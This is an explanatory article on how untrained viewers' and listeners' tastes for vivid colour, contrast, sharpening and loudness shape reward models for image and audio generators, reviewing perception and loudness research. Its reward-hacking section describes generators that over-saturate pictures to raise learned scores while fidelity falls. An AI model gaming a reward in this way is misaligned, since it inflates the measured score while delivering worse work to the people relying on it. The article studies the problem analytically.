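# Untrained taste for vivid colour, strong contrast, sharpening and loud sound, and its effect on learned rewards for image and audio generators

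## What the four adjustments change, and how a human choice becomes a reward

Text-to-image generators produce a picture from a written description, called a prompt, and audio generators produce speech or music in a similar way. Developers often tune these models on human comparisons, in which people see or hear two outputs and pick one. Suppose, as an illustration, that 100 people compare a photograph of a harbour with a copy whose colour saturation has been raised by 30 per cent, and 70 of them pick the more vivid copy. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such votes to score any picture, and the generator then learns to make pictures that score well. Those 70 people preferred one moderate increase. If the reward model has learned that more colour always means a higher score, the generator can keep adding colour well past the point where they would have stopped.

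The same can happen with contrast, sharpening and loudness. Any editing program offers all four adjustments, and each is simple enough to show with a few numbers.

### Colour, contrast and sharpness

Chroma is a colour's distance from a grey of the same lightness. In CIELAB, a standard colour space, L is lightness, a and b are positions on the green–red and blue–yellow axes, and chroma is C = √(a² + b²). Saturation is chroma relative to lightness, roughly C/L. An orange-brown patch with L = 50, a = 30 and b = 40 has a chroma of 50 and a saturation of 1.0. Multiplying a and b by 1.3, as in the harbour edit, raises the chroma to 65 and the saturation to 1.3. Darkening the original patch to L = 40 instead leaves its chroma at 50 but raises its saturation to 1.25, so the terms are not interchangeable, though people often use them loosely.

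Both numbers only approximate how vivid a viewer finds the colours, and in some scenes they do so poorly. In *Perception of saturation in natural objects*, Hedjar, Toscani and Gegenfurtner (2023) showed observers pairs of objects, either fruit or computer-rendered matte shapes, and asked which looked more saturated. Observers overwhelmingly chose objects whose lighter points also had higher chroma, as they do on real surfaces, even though the alternatives had higher mean and maximum saturation.

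Contrast is the spread between light and dark, and a common measure of it is the standard deviation of luminance (the light intensity of each pixel). Four pixels at 40, 60, 40 and 60 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A simple contrast adjustment moves every pixel away from the mean by a factor c:

new value = mean + c × (old value − mean)

With c = 1.5 the pixels become 35, 65, 35 and 65, and the standard deviation rises to 15. Cameras usually increase contrast with a tone curve, a function that assigns an output brightness to every input brightness. *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) explains that a curve for the whole image must rise steadily and stay between 0 and 1. A curve that is steep in the midtones must therefore be flatter elsewhere, so increasing midtone contrast reduces detail in the shadows or the highlights.

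Sharpening raises contrast at edges. The usual simple method, unsharp masking, blurs a copy of the image, subtracts the copy from the original so that only fine detail remains, and adds a multiple k of that detail back:

output = image + k(image − blurred image)

The table shows a row of six pixels across an edge from dark grey to light grey, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The blur replaces each pixel's value with the average of that pixel and its two neighbours.

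| Step | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 60 | 60 | 60 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Blurred image | 60 | 60 | 90 | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | −30 | +30 | 0 | 0 |
| Output, k = 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 45 | 165 | 150 | 150 |
| Output, k = 2 | 60 | 60 | 0 | 210 | 150 | 150 |

At k = 0.5 the step at the edge grows from 90 to 120 and the picture looks crisper. At k = 2 it grows to 210, with a black line along the dark side of the edge and a bright line along the light side. These lines are called halos, and a wider blur makes them wider. At k = 3 the dark pixel would need a value of −30, which no display can show, so it stays at 0. The method only exaggerates differences already in the file, including noise, so no value of k adds detail that the camera missed. In *Single image deep defocus estimation and its applications* (2021),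 a uniform gain of 2 sharpened the blurred background of a test photograph unpleasantly and over-sharpened areas already in focus. No formula gives the right amount of sharpening. *Mobile Computational Photography* leaves both k and the strength of the blur to trial and error, and notes that no definition of sharpness matches perceived quality perfectly.

### Loudness and compression

Engineers compare sound levels in decibels (dB). The difference between two amplitudes in decibels is 20 × log₁₀(A₂/A₁), so +6 dB roughly doubles the amplitude and +20 dB multiplies it by ten. In a digital recording, the largest possible value is 0 dBFS (decibels relative to full scale), and a signal that reaches half that value has a peak level of about −6 dBFS. Loudness is the level a listener perceives, and the standard estimate of it, in LUFS, is an average level that weights some frequencies more than others.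 Turning a whole recording up by 6 dB raises its LUFS value by 6 and doesn't change the balance between its loud and quiet passages.

That only works while the louder wave stays within full scale. A tone that peaks at 0.8 of full scale would need to reach 1.6 after a 6 dB boost, but the file's limit is 1.0, so the tops of the wave are cut flat, which is called clipping. Clipping adds frequencies that the original did not contain, and listeners hear them as distortion.

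How loud a recording can get before it clips depends on its crest factor, the gap in decibels between its peak level and its average (root-mean-square) level. A pure tone has a crest factor of 3 dB. *Consumer-Grade Headphones for Children*, a test of volume limiters, used a standard noise signal that has a crest factor of 6.5 dB and imitates the narrowed range of levels in studio recordings. If two recordings have the same peak level, the one with the smaller crest factor has the higher average level and will usually sound louder.

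Dynamic range compression shrinks the crest factor. Dynamic range is the difference between the highest and lowest levels in a recording. In live classical music, the peaks can be 70 dB or more above the quietest moments, according to *Listening to Music Through Hearing Aids*, whereas much recorded music, especially pop, has been compressed. A typical studio compressor turns down only the sound that exceeds a threshold. *Hearing Aids* defines the compression ratio as the change in input level divided by the change in output level.

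With a threshold of −20 dBFS and a ratio of 4:1, a loud passage at −4 dBFS, which is 16 dB above the threshold, comes out only 4 dB above it, at −16 dBFS. A quiet passage at −30 dBFS is unchanged. The engineer can then turn everything up by 12 dB, which returns the loud passage to −4 dBFS and raises the quiet one to −18 dBFS. The recording as a whole is now louder, though its peaks are no higher, and the gap between the passages has shrunk from 26 dB to 14 dB. Limiting is the same operation with a ratio so high that the output barely rises above the threshold.

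The example changed loudness and dynamic range together, so a listener might prefer the compressed version only because it is louder. In loudness matching, the experimenter plays both versions at the same LUFS value, and any remaining preference is then about compression.

### From votes to a score

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected votes through a web app. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one and the comparison repeats. The app gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. The votes don't include reasons, so a user who picks the vivid harbour may have liked the colour, the clouds or the boat.

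The app recruited through social media, and most of its users were presumably untrained judges, meaning people who have not learned to judge images or sound through study, a profession or a test laboratory. Paid labellers can also be untrained. For the later dataset in *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors and gave the labellers an orientation and a test, but still described the group as average annotators without specialised training in art appreciation.

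To turn votes into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model. It converts the difference between two scores, rA and rB, into the probability that a voter prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two images with equal scores each have a 50 per cent predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two raises it to 88. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. During training, the network scores both images in a pair, the formula converts the scores into P, the predicted probability of the voter's actual choice, and the training procedure adjusts the network to reduce the loss, −log P. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) presents this as the standard objective for text-to-image reward models. Kirstain and colleagues use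 an equivalent formula and count a tie as half a vote for each image.

For the harbour pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the actual share of 0.7, which corresponds to a score gap of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Another thousand votes with the same split would make the estimate of that gap more certain but would not widen it, so a moderate majority does not on its own produce an extreme score gap.

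The problem arises with pictures that nobody voted on, because a reward model applies the same parameters to every picture. If the more vivid picture wins in thousands of pairs, the network can reduce its loss by giving more colourful pictures higher scores in general. Suppose it learns to add 0.85 points for every 30 per cent of extra saturation. A picture of a harbour with saturation raised by 120 per cent then scores 3.4 points more than the original, and the formula predicts that 97 per cent of voters would prefer it, even though no voter has seen it. Real networks may not extrapolate in a straight line, and whether they do has to be measured, but the training objective does not rule this out. The same arithmetic applies to two audio clips that differ by a few decibels.

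Four scorers, or families of scorers, appear often in work on image generators. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor, which Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, differs from the others in two ways. It learned from ratings on a scale of 1 to 10 rather than from pairwise votes, and, as *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) points out, it ignores the prompt. ImageReward, from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) in *ImageReward*, learned from about 137,000 comparisons by annotators who had studied written labelling criteria. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore on the Pick-a-Pic votes. The HPS (Human Preference Score) series includes HPS v2, trained on 798,090 choices, and the version that Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) trained on 1.17 million comparisons in *HPSv3*.

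### What developers do with the score

One use of predicted ratings is to filter training data. LAION, a non-profit that compiles open datasets, collected 5.86 billion image–text pairs from the web. Keeping only English-captioned images with a predicted rating of at least 4.5 left about 1.2 billion, and a cut-off of 6.5 left about 625,000. Taylor and colleagues report that Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its generator, Stable Diffusion, on the filtered collection. Filters also select training data for other scorers. For the HPSv3 dataset, Ma and colleagues ran an aesthetic predictor on photographs from the internet and kept the top 10 per cent in each category. Any bias in the predictor could therefore influence which photographs the next scorer learned from.

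Researchers also rank models with these scores. Xu and colleagues compared six generators on real users' prompts, and average ImageReward scores put them in the same order as human evaluation did, although the researchers themselves were the human evaluators. A developer can also rank single images by generating many for one prompt and keeping the one with the highest score.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the generator. The generator produces several images for a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. This repeats for hundreds or thousands of steps. Xu and colleagues proposed a more direct method that passes the gradient of the score back into the generator, so that each update moves it in the direction that raises the score. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026)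 still uses preference rewards to train generators, but adds rewards aimed at known ways of gaming them.

A bias in the score does far more damage in reinforcement learning than in a filter. A filter chooses among existing pictures, so it cannot return one more saturated than the most saturated in the pool. Reinforcement learning can keep pushing the generator towards more saturated pictures, up to the limit of what pixel values can represent.

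### Reward hacking and exploitable biases

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking, in which optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The paper calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. It proves that when the system may adopt any randomised behaviour, a proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant. One should therefore expect any learned score to be hackable in principle, and ask which of its errors an optimiser is likely to find.

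Definitions of reward hacking differ on how poor the result must be. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares the optimised system with a base policy, meaning its behaviour before optimisation or some other normal standard, and counts it as hacking only if the true reward falls below that baseline. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (Ba, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to image generators whose scores rise while people judge the pictures to be worse. Suppose a generator starts at a quality of 5 out of 10, climbs to 7 during training and then slips to 6 while its score keeps rising. The stricter definition would not count this as hacking, because 6 is still above the baseline, even though the last stretch of training made the pictures worse. For questions of taste, it is more useful to define reward hacking broadly, as raising the measured reward while the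 quality it stands for stagnates or falls.

An exploitable reward bias makes this possible. A reward model has such a bias when a cue raises the score, the generator can easily change that cue, and pushing it further does not improve the intended quality.

One can easily test whether a cue raises the score by altering only that cue in a set of images or recordings and scoring them again. The adjustments described above are simple to make. Saturation, contrast and loudness each need little more than one multiplication applied everywhere, and sharpening needs a blur and a subtraction, whereas drawing a hand with the right number of fingers takes skill. The form of the reward adds to the incentive to use these easy adjustments because, as *AutoRubric-T2I* observes, a standard image reward combines object correctness, layout, faithfulness to the prompt and visual quality into a single number.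 Points gained on colour can then offset points lost on a badly drawn hand. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, saw something close to this in a generator trained on an HPS reward. Its pictures became over-saturated as their objects lost fidelity.

The remaining condition, that more of the cue adds no quality, is the hard one to establish, and it depends on how strong the cue already is. If most viewers prefer the harbour with 30 per cent more saturation, a reward model that scores it higher accurately reflects their preference. The bias begins at the level where viewers' liking stops increasing but the score keeps rising. Finding that level requires human judgements and model scores for the same pictures, at cue strengths both below and above it.

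## What untrained viewers choose in colour, contrast and sharpness

Viewers prefer stronger colour only up to a fairly modest level. In one laboratory experiment, the highest-rated versions of two photographs had 20 per cent more chroma than the originals, and versions with 80 per cent more received lower ratings. Ratings also peak for contrast and sharpening, but the preferred level varies between people and pictures. Much of this research aimed to improve televisions, monitors and printers, and the earliest of these experiments appeared thirty years before Pick-a-Pic.

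### Colour: quality peaks slightly beyond naturalness

*Perceptual Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes* (Fedorovskaya, Blommaert and de Ridder, 1993) reported that people generally prefer a photograph with more colour than the original. The same researchers gave a fuller account in *Chroma Variations and Perceived Quality of Color Images of Natural Scenes* (1997). They changed the chroma of every pixel in images of four natural scenes, keeping lightness and hue constant. They did this in CIELUV, a colour space much like CIELAB, in which equal distances are meant to look like about equal differences in colour.

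In some versions they multiplied each pixel's chroma by a constant, and in others they added or subtracted a fixed amount. Suppose a photograph contains a weathered wall with a chroma of 5 and a red boat with a chroma of 60. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 6 and 72, so the gap between them widens from 55 to 66. Adding 12 gives 17 and 72, which raises the average further but leaves the gap at 55. Using both methods let the researchers separate the effect of average chroma from that of its spread, and they found that perceived colourfulness depended on both. Kalenova, Toivanen and Bochko, who ran similar tests with a different colour model, describe perceived colourfulness as a linear function of the mean and standard deviation of chroma.

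Across three experiments, subjects rated quality, colourfulness and naturalness on a ten-point scale. Their quality ratings followed naturalness closely, but they generally preferred slightly more colourful versions. As chroma increases, quality and naturalness ratings both rise to a peak and then fall, but quality peaks at a slightly higher chroma. In the narrow range between the two peaks, more chroma makes viewers like the picture more but find it less natural.

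In *Naturalness and image quality* (de Ridder, Blommaert and Fedorovskaya, 1995), ten subjects rated pictures with altered chroma or hue. Quality and naturalness ratings were generally linearly related, with a "small but systematic" deviation for changes in chroma and none for changes in hue. Both ratings fell as soon as colours shifted from their original hues, and hue affected them more than chroma did.

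de Ridder (1996), in another paper titled *Naturalness and Image Quality*, varied saturation at several levels of lightness. Quality and naturalness followed an inverted U at every level, while perceived colourfulness simply kept rising. So viewers could see that the colour was still getting stronger, and past a certain point they liked it less. The gap between quality and naturalness was most noticeable at the original lightness and shrank as the pictures got darker, almost certainly because a dim picture leaves less room for colours that are vivid and still attractive, though the experiment did not test that reason.

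*Influence of Chroma Variations on Naturalness and Image Quality of Stereoscopic Images* (Kuijsters, IJsselsteijn and colleagues, 2009), a later replication, gives the clearest numbers. Twenty people viewed two scenes on a 42-inch display that could show depth without glasses. The researchers multiplied chroma by 0.4, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 or 1.8 and showed each version flat and at four depths, for 60 pictures in all. Participants rated quality, naturalness and depth in separate sessions, on a scale from "bad" to "excellent". Quality ratings were highest at 1.2 and naturalness ratings at unchanged chroma (1.0), and both were lower at 1.8.

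Ratings in that experiment rose and fell substantially with chroma, but the gap between the two peaks was tiny. For the flat pictures, chroma had no statistically significant effect on the difference between quality and naturalness ratings. For the stereoscopic ones it did, but it explained only about 0.1 per cent of the variation in that difference. The experiment tested no chroma levels between 1.0 and 1.2 or between 1.2 and 1.4, so the true optimum could be anywhere in that region. At high chroma, the display could not show some colours, so the software clipped those pixels to the nearest values the screen could produce. Some of the fall at 1.8 may therefore come from detail lost to clipping, which would also happen in an ordinary image file.

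### Why people might like colours they find unnatural

Janssen and Blommaert (1997), in *Image Quality Semantics*, proposed that a good picture needs both usefulness, meaning that viewers can tell the things in it apart, and naturalness, meaning that it matches what they remember of the real world. Multiplying chroma moves different colours further apart, so a red boat stands out more from a brown wall. Up to a point, viewers may accept a less natural picture in exchange for this clearer separation.

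A little algebra shows why the exchange produces a small shift. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that multiplying chroma by k changes naturalness by −a(k − 1)², so that the original (k = 1) looks most natural, and that usefulness contributes b × k. Quality is then

Q = −a(k − 1)² + bk

and it peaks at k = 1 + b/(2a). With a = 10 and b = 4, the peak is at 1.2. Naturalness barely changes close to its own peak, so even a weak benefit from extra colour pulls the quality peak past it. Further out, naturalness falls faster and faster, and the benefit can't keep up.

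This theory predicts that spreading colours apart should separate the peaks for quality and naturalness, while merely shifting them should not. Kuijsters and colleagues report in their review of earlier work that the hue experiments fit this prediction, as did one that varied the colour of white from yellowish (4,650 K) to bluish (10,300 K). In both cases, quality and naturalness fell together. When researchers raised the brightness contrast of black-and-white photographs, however, people preferred the higher-contrast versions even though they recognised that these looked somewhat unnatural.

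The replication gave the theory less support. The theory predicts that stereoscopic depth will raise quality ratings, because depth should make a scene look more natural and its parts easier to tell apart. Naturalness did rise, but quality stayed flat and then dropped at the greatest depth. The researchers attribute the drop to blur in their display, which is plausible, but blur at the greatest depth does not explain why smaller depths brought no improvement. In the theory's favour, higher chroma slightly increased perceived depth, even in flat pictures, as expected if colour helps people separate near things from far ones.

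Another explanation is that people often remember familiar objects as more saturated than they are, so a faithful photograph can look a bit dull by comparison. Fedorovskaya and de Ridder (2013), in *Subjective matters*, looked back on the chroma experiments and noted that added colourfulness had raised naturalness as well as quality in every scene except a highly saturated professional portrait. Memory could explain that result, but it doesn't explain the gap between the naturalness and quality peaks as well. People judge naturalness against memory too, so a vivid memory should shift both peaks equally towards higher chroma. Both explanations may be right, with memory shifting both peaks and usefulness separating them.

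### Contrast, and the point where enhancement becomes too much

In his thesis at the Rochester Institute of Technology, *Perceived image contrast and observer preference* (2000), Anthony Calabria changed the lightness, chroma or sharpness of photographs and showed them in pairs. In some experiments people chose the picture that seemed to have more contrast, and in others the one they preferred. At least 32 people took part in each experiment. Pictures with identical lightness in every pixel differed in perceived contrast when their chroma differed, and so did pictures with the same black and white points when one was sharper. A person who votes for a sharpened or more colourful picture may therefore be responding to contrast that can't be measured from luminance.

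Calabria and his colleague Mark Fairchild published this work in two parts, *Perceived Image Contrast and Observer Preference I* (2003) on the experiments and *Perceived Image Contrast and Observer Preference II* (2003) on models of the data. More than seventy observers judged five pictorial images over four months. Preference rose with perceived contrast and then fell, forming a reversed U, according to the summary in *Individual Contrast Preferences in Natural Images* (Cherepkova, Amirshahi and Pedersen, 2024). The second part adds that people perceive a picture's contrast relative to the version they would like best. On this view, viewers have some idea of how much contrast a picture should have, even without seeing the original.

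Azimian, Torkamani Azar and Amirshahi (2021), in *How Good is Too Good?*, gave observers a low-contrast and a high-contrast version of each picture at different times, and asked them to enhance each version until any further enhancement would lower its quality. Observers largely agreed on the stopping point, and it was nearly the same from either start. If they had simply liked adding a certain amount of contrast, they should have finished higher when they started higher. The instructions told them that a stopping point existed, so the experiment can't show that they would have looked for one unprompted, but the instructions less easily explain why both starts led to nearly the same point.

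Correcting bad lighting has a similar optimum. Bai and Reibman (2018) describe visual quality as rising and then falling as the correction gets stronger. They measured how unnatural a correction looks by checking whether it reverses which of two neighbouring areas is lighter, as when a face that was darker than the wall behind it ends up brighter.

*Quality Evaluation of Contrast-Enhanced Images* (Kadyrova and Pedersen, 2026) reports the most direct test on people without experience in image quality. The 30 non-expert observers were mostly Kazakhs, with an average age of 24.5. In a dark room, each observer saw pairs of pictures and chose the one with the higher quality. Each of the 30 scenes came in five versions, the original and the output of four enhancement algorithms. Nobody told the observers that the originals were included or that the versions differed in contrast. Of the four algorithms,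 CLAHE raises contrast region by region and caps the increase, Retinex compensates for uneven lighting, AGCWD mainly brightens, and FCCE is designed to raise contrast while keeping a natural look.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the choices. The last column below converts each score into the predicted chance of beating the original.

| Version | Score | Chance of beating the original |
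|---|---|---|
| CLAHE | 0.18 | 56% |
| Retinex | 0.09 | 54% |
| Original | −0.05 | – |
| AGCWD | −0.05 | 50% |
| FCCE | −0.17 | 47% |

Both preferred methods beat the original by a statistically significant margin, but 56 per cent is a mild preference. FCCE lost by a statistically significant margin, and the researchers think this was probably because it over-enhanced the pictures and left artefacts. It also failed to bring out detail in the shadows in several scenes. The original ranked first in only three of the 30 scenes, so some enhancement usually helped, although no method was best for every scene.

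These results give little evidence of where preference peaks, because the four algorithms differ in kind as well as in strength. AGCWD's pictures were brighter and FCCE's often darker, so people may have been voting on brightness. Testing one kind of enhancement at increasing strengths avoids this problem, but the range has to extend far enough to show where preference falls. Participants in *Original art paintings are chosen over their "color-rotated" versions* still chose the enhanced paintings over the originals at the largest increase in colour contrast shown, 45 per cent.

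### How much sharpening people like

Edge enhancement improves a slightly soft photograph up to a point, beyond which the picture looks unnatural. Lin, Gai and Kassim (2006), in *Perceptual impact of edge sharpness in images*, used viewing tests to find what they call the most eye-pleasing sharpness. Its baseline was about 2.6 times the just-noticeable difference, the smallest change a viewer can detect at that place in the picture. The optimum also depended on how much the sharpening raised contrast in the surrounding area.

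That is not far above the threshold. In the earlier sharpening example, the step from dark to light measured 90 and grew by 60 for each unit of the sharpening strength k. If the smallest growth a viewer could notice were 10, the most pleasing growth would be 26, which corresponds to k of about 0.43. At k = 2 the step grows by 120, or twelve just-noticeable differences. The figure of 10 is invented, and a real threshold varies across the picture.

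Results for camera-phone pictures were much less definite. For *User Preference in Detail-Enhancement Adjustments for Images Captured by Camera Phones* (2019), Pawan Khake edited selfies and food photographs with clarity, contrast and sharpness controls. The pictures came in low-ISO and high-ISO versions (ISO is the camera setting for sensitivity to light). Participants slightly preferred some adjustments and levels of adjustment over others, but none of these preferences was statistically significant, and they varied with the person and the picture. Participants leaned towards enhanced pictures taken at low ISO; pictures taken at high ISO usually have more noise, which sharpening exaggerates.

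This null result counts against the idea that people reliably choose the sharper of two pictures, whatever the pictures show. It doesn't show that people are indifferent to sharpening. The average could also be close to zero because half of them like a crisper selfie and half dislike it, or because the levels tested fell on either side of the amount people like best and were about equally good.

Viewers tend to want less sharpening for faces and areas of flat colour than for heavily textured scenes. Few people want the fine detail in a face brought out, and flat areas contain little to sharpen except noise. The best amount of sharpening can also differ between types of screen.

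### How the subject, the display and the comparison change the answer

Colour preferences also depend on the subject. Kalenova and colleagues found that quality peaked close to the original for some scenes and far from it for others. *The Effectiveness of Colour Appearance Attributes for Enhancing Image Preference and Naturalness* (Zhu, Luo and colleagues, 2016) also found that the effect of a colour change varied with image content. Calabria, however, reported that his preference scales did not depend on the image. He used five pictorial images, so his result may hold for ordinary photographs that start with similar levels of colour and contrast, but not for faces, unusually vivid scenes or pictures that have already been edited.

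The preference for vivid colour can reverse for skin. Fedorovskaya and de Ridder cite older work on Caucasian skin under a standard daylight, in which the colour people preferred was close to the one they remembered but differed significantly from real skin. On the standard chromaticity diagram, the remembered colour lies about 0.053 from the white point and the measured one about 0.075. Viewers apparently preferred skin less saturated than it really is. Those preferences depended on culture, so the numbers shouldn't be read as a general rule for skin.

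*Color reproduction and the naturalness constraint* (1999) reports that people judged the naturalness of skin, grass and sky more consistently than that of a shirt, which could be any colour. The paper proposes that the object whose colour viewers judge most strictly determines how natural the whole picture looks. Extra chroma could therefore improve the sea and the boats in a harbour scene but still spoil the picture by turning a fisherman's face orange, even if the face fills only a small part of it.

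Whether snow looks tinted depends largely on how the software adds colour. Multiplying all chroma values by 1.2 takes snow with a chroma of 2 to 2.4, which nobody will notice, but adding 12 takes it to 14, which is a visible tint. Raising contrast can clip snow's remaining detail to white, because snow is already bright.

Researchers have had mixed success predicting these effects from simple measurements. Cherepkova and colleagues used 499 photographs tagged "mountain", including snow, blue skies, sunsets and night scenes, and found no significant relation between preferred contrast and a picture's original contrast, lightness, colourfulness or complexity. Kadyrova and Pedersen also failed to predict the effects from average lightness, saturation and level of detail. For colour, the starting level seems to matter. *Subjective evaluation of natural high-saturated images on a wide gamut display*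 (Kumakura, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) found that whether people preferred the original or a more saturated version depended on the original's chroma.

Kumakura and colleagues used a wide-gamut display, which can show more saturated colours than an ordinary one. Their second experiment may be the strongest evidence against a sharp peak. After finding the level of chroma that viewers liked best, they showed pictures below and above that level and asked viewers to rate valence (how pleasant a picture feels) and arousal (how stirring it feels). Neither rating got worse when chroma exceeded the preferred level. The valence result matters more, because pleasantness is close to a measure of quality, while even a garish picture can be stirring. At least on a wide-gamut screen, people may have a favourite level and yet feel no worse about pictures somewhat beyond it. This fits a peak with a flat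 top better than one with steep sides, so the fall that Kuijsters and colleagues saw at 1.8 may not begin immediately after 1.2.

Whether viewers can see the original picture may matter even more. For *Preferred lightness and chromatic image contrast reproduction*, Cuciurean-Zapan (1997) made ink-jet prints of three pictorial images and two business graphics, varying their lightness contrast, their chromatic contrast or both. When people judged the pictorial prints without seeing the original, they preferred on average an increase in both kinds of contrast. When they could compare the prints with the original on a monitor, they preferred on average a decrease, either in lightness contrast alone or in both. Preferences for the business graphics reversed in a similar way. The difference between paper and a glowing screen could explain part of the switch, and people who see the original may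 also judge how accurate a print is instead of how much they like it. People who vote on generated pictures have no original to check, so their situation resembles the first condition, in which people preferred more contrast.

Viewing time is a weakness in all this work. Cherepkova and colleagues report an average decision time of roughly one second. Kadyrova and Pedersen set no time limit, and their sessions lasted about 17 minutes. If each observer saw all ten pairs for each of the 30 scenes, that left less than four seconds per pair, including the time to click. Kuijsters and colleagues kept each picture on screen until the participant had rated it. None of these three experiments compared a first glance with a long look, or tested whether people still liked the vivid version after seeing it every day for a week.

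### Differences between people

Cherepkova and colleagues designed their experiment to find individual tastes. Each viewer saw three versions of a photograph, with low, medium and high contrast, and chose one. The software then offered three new versions around that choice. Choosing the middle version halved the difference between versions, and choosing lower contrast twice in a row, or higher contrast twice in a row, doubled it. The process usually ended when the last few choices were too similar for a viewer to tell apart. Twenty-five people finished all the pictures, and the researchers excluded three whose choices were fast and inconsistent.

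Most of the remaining 22 preferred contrast close to the original, but eight had a median choice below that level and a few had a median well above it. The researchers used k-means clustering to sort everyone into low-contrast, natural-contrast and high-contrast groups. This method produces as many groups as the user requests, so it doesn't prove that there are three types of viewer. Tests between pairs of observers give better evidence that viewers differ, because they found that some people's choices differed consistently from others' across the same photographs.

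Averages can hide opposite tastes. Fedorovskaya and de Ridder describe two people who rated 34 pixelated pictures for visual harmony. Edge contrast explained at least 60 per cent of the variation in each person's ratings, but one found stronger edges less harmonious and the other found them more harmonious. Combining their ratings would have made the relation disappear. A separate analysis in the same paper predicted how each of five observers rated 126 pictures. Sharper edges raised the predicted quality for all five, though the weight ranged from 0.26 to 0.89. The observers agreed less on colour. The highest chroma in the picture mattered for three of them, the spread of chroma for a fourth, and neither for the fifth.

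Kadyrova and Pedersen found similar divisions among their non-experts. One group liked the brightened AGCWD pictures and disliked CLAHE, the overall winner. Another rated FCCE highly although it finished last overall, and one woman preferred the originals. Eight Norwegians who took a similar test put Retinex first and CLAHE third, a difference the researchers suggest could be cultural. But eight people are too few to confirm this, and each nationality used a different monitor. Age may also matter. Research covered in *Factors impacting human-perceived visual quality on television displays* found that older viewers need a brighter picture, and that age affected video quality ratings while differences between men and women were minor.

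People also disagree when they adjust images themselves. In *Image enhancement dataset for evaluation of image quality metrics* (2022), five ordinary users adjusted the brightness, contrast, saturation, sharpness and warmth of 16 photographs. Contrast was among the settings that varied most between users.

### How many of these viewers had no training

Of these studies, only Kadyrova and Pedersen's clearly recruited untrained judges, and they state this only about the 30 Central Asian observers, not the eight Norwegians. In the experiment by Cherepkova and colleagues, 25 of the 37 participants had a background in image processing or photography. Nine of the 20 participants in the chroma replication worked for Philips Research, and the other eleven were students doing their graduation projects there. The abstracts of the original chroma experiments refer to the participants only as "subjects".

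The best evidence for a peak in colour preference comes largely from people whose training is either technical or undescribed. The one study that clearly used untrained viewers tested contrast, with algorithms that don't form a graded series. Untrained viewers probably have a peak too, since 80 per cent more chroma can make a face look sunburnt to anybody, but it could be higher or flatter than the peak for Philips employees. The experiments support a taste for moderate enhancement, at around 20 per cent extra chroma in the one case with a usable number, though for some people and some pictures the best amount is none.

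## Whether listeners prefer loud sound or compressed sound

People who compare two versions of a recording tend to choose the louder one, at least up to a point. Liking loud sound is different from liking compressed sound, though record companies and musicians have often treated this preference for loudness as a reason to compress music heavily. When experimenters play both versions at the same loudness, untrained listeners often don't notice even strong limiting, and most of them like the limited version less if the limiting is heavy enough to hear.

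### Why louder recordings are usually more compressed

A listener can turn up the volume without compressing anything. A record company can't control the playback volume, so it has to raise the level of the recording itself. Once the peaks are close to the 0 dBFS ceiling, raising the average level further means reducing the crest factor, the gap between the peaks and the average level.

An engineer might take a finished track with a loudness of −14 LUFS and peaks at −1 dBFS, turn it up by 6 dB, and use a limiter to hold the peaks at −1 dBFS. A streaming service would then play the new version at its standard loudness.

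| Step | Loudness | Highest peak | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original track | −14 LUFS | −1 dBFS | 13 dB |
| Turned up by 6 dB | −8 LUFS | +5 dBFS | 13 dB |
| Limited | −8 LUFS | −1 dBFS | 7 dB |
| Turned down by the streaming service | −14 LUFS | −7 dBFS | 7 dB |

The limiter takes 6 dB off the highest peaks. It also lowers the average a little, which the table ignores because peaks are brief.

As of late 2026, Spotify plays tracks at −14 LUFS by default and lowers the volume of anything louder. The original track is already at −14 LUFS, so it plays unchanged, and the engineer's compressed version is turned down to match it. The only remaining difference is that a drum hit in the compressed version rises 7 dB above the average level instead of 13 dB. Spotify's help page for musicians, *Track not as loud as others?*, notes that the peaks of the more dynamic track may feel louder by contrast.

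These versions can also be used to test each preference separately. Playing the original beside the turned-down version compares the two at matched loudness, and playing the original at two volumes changes only the level.

### The loudness war and what streaming changed

The "loudness war" is the music industry's competition to release the loudest recordings. Vickers (2010) analysed it using game theory in *The Loudness War*. If two labels expect radio stations to play their songs back to back, each can gain from the comparison by making its song louder. Once both have done so, neither has an advantage and both songs have lost dynamic range. In a later article, Vickers traced the competition to the belief that louder recordings sell better, and presented evidence against a significant link between loudness and either sales or listeners' preferences.

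Serrà and colleagues found that recorded music was getting louder by about one decibel every eight years, according to Scientific American's *Is Pop Music Evolving, or Is It Just Getting Louder?* The pressure for louder recordings has typically come from musicians and record companies. Ronan (2023) writes that they request very heavy compression against the advice of mastering engineers, who prepare recordings for release.

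Listeners don't turn a song down when it is only slightly louder than others. *Loudness Normalisation* (Ronan, Sazdov and Ward, 2014) describes an experiment in which people became likely to lower the volume after an increase of 2 or 3 dB, but raised it only after a drop of 6 dB. A song that is a decibel or two louder than the songs around it can therefore keep its advantage.

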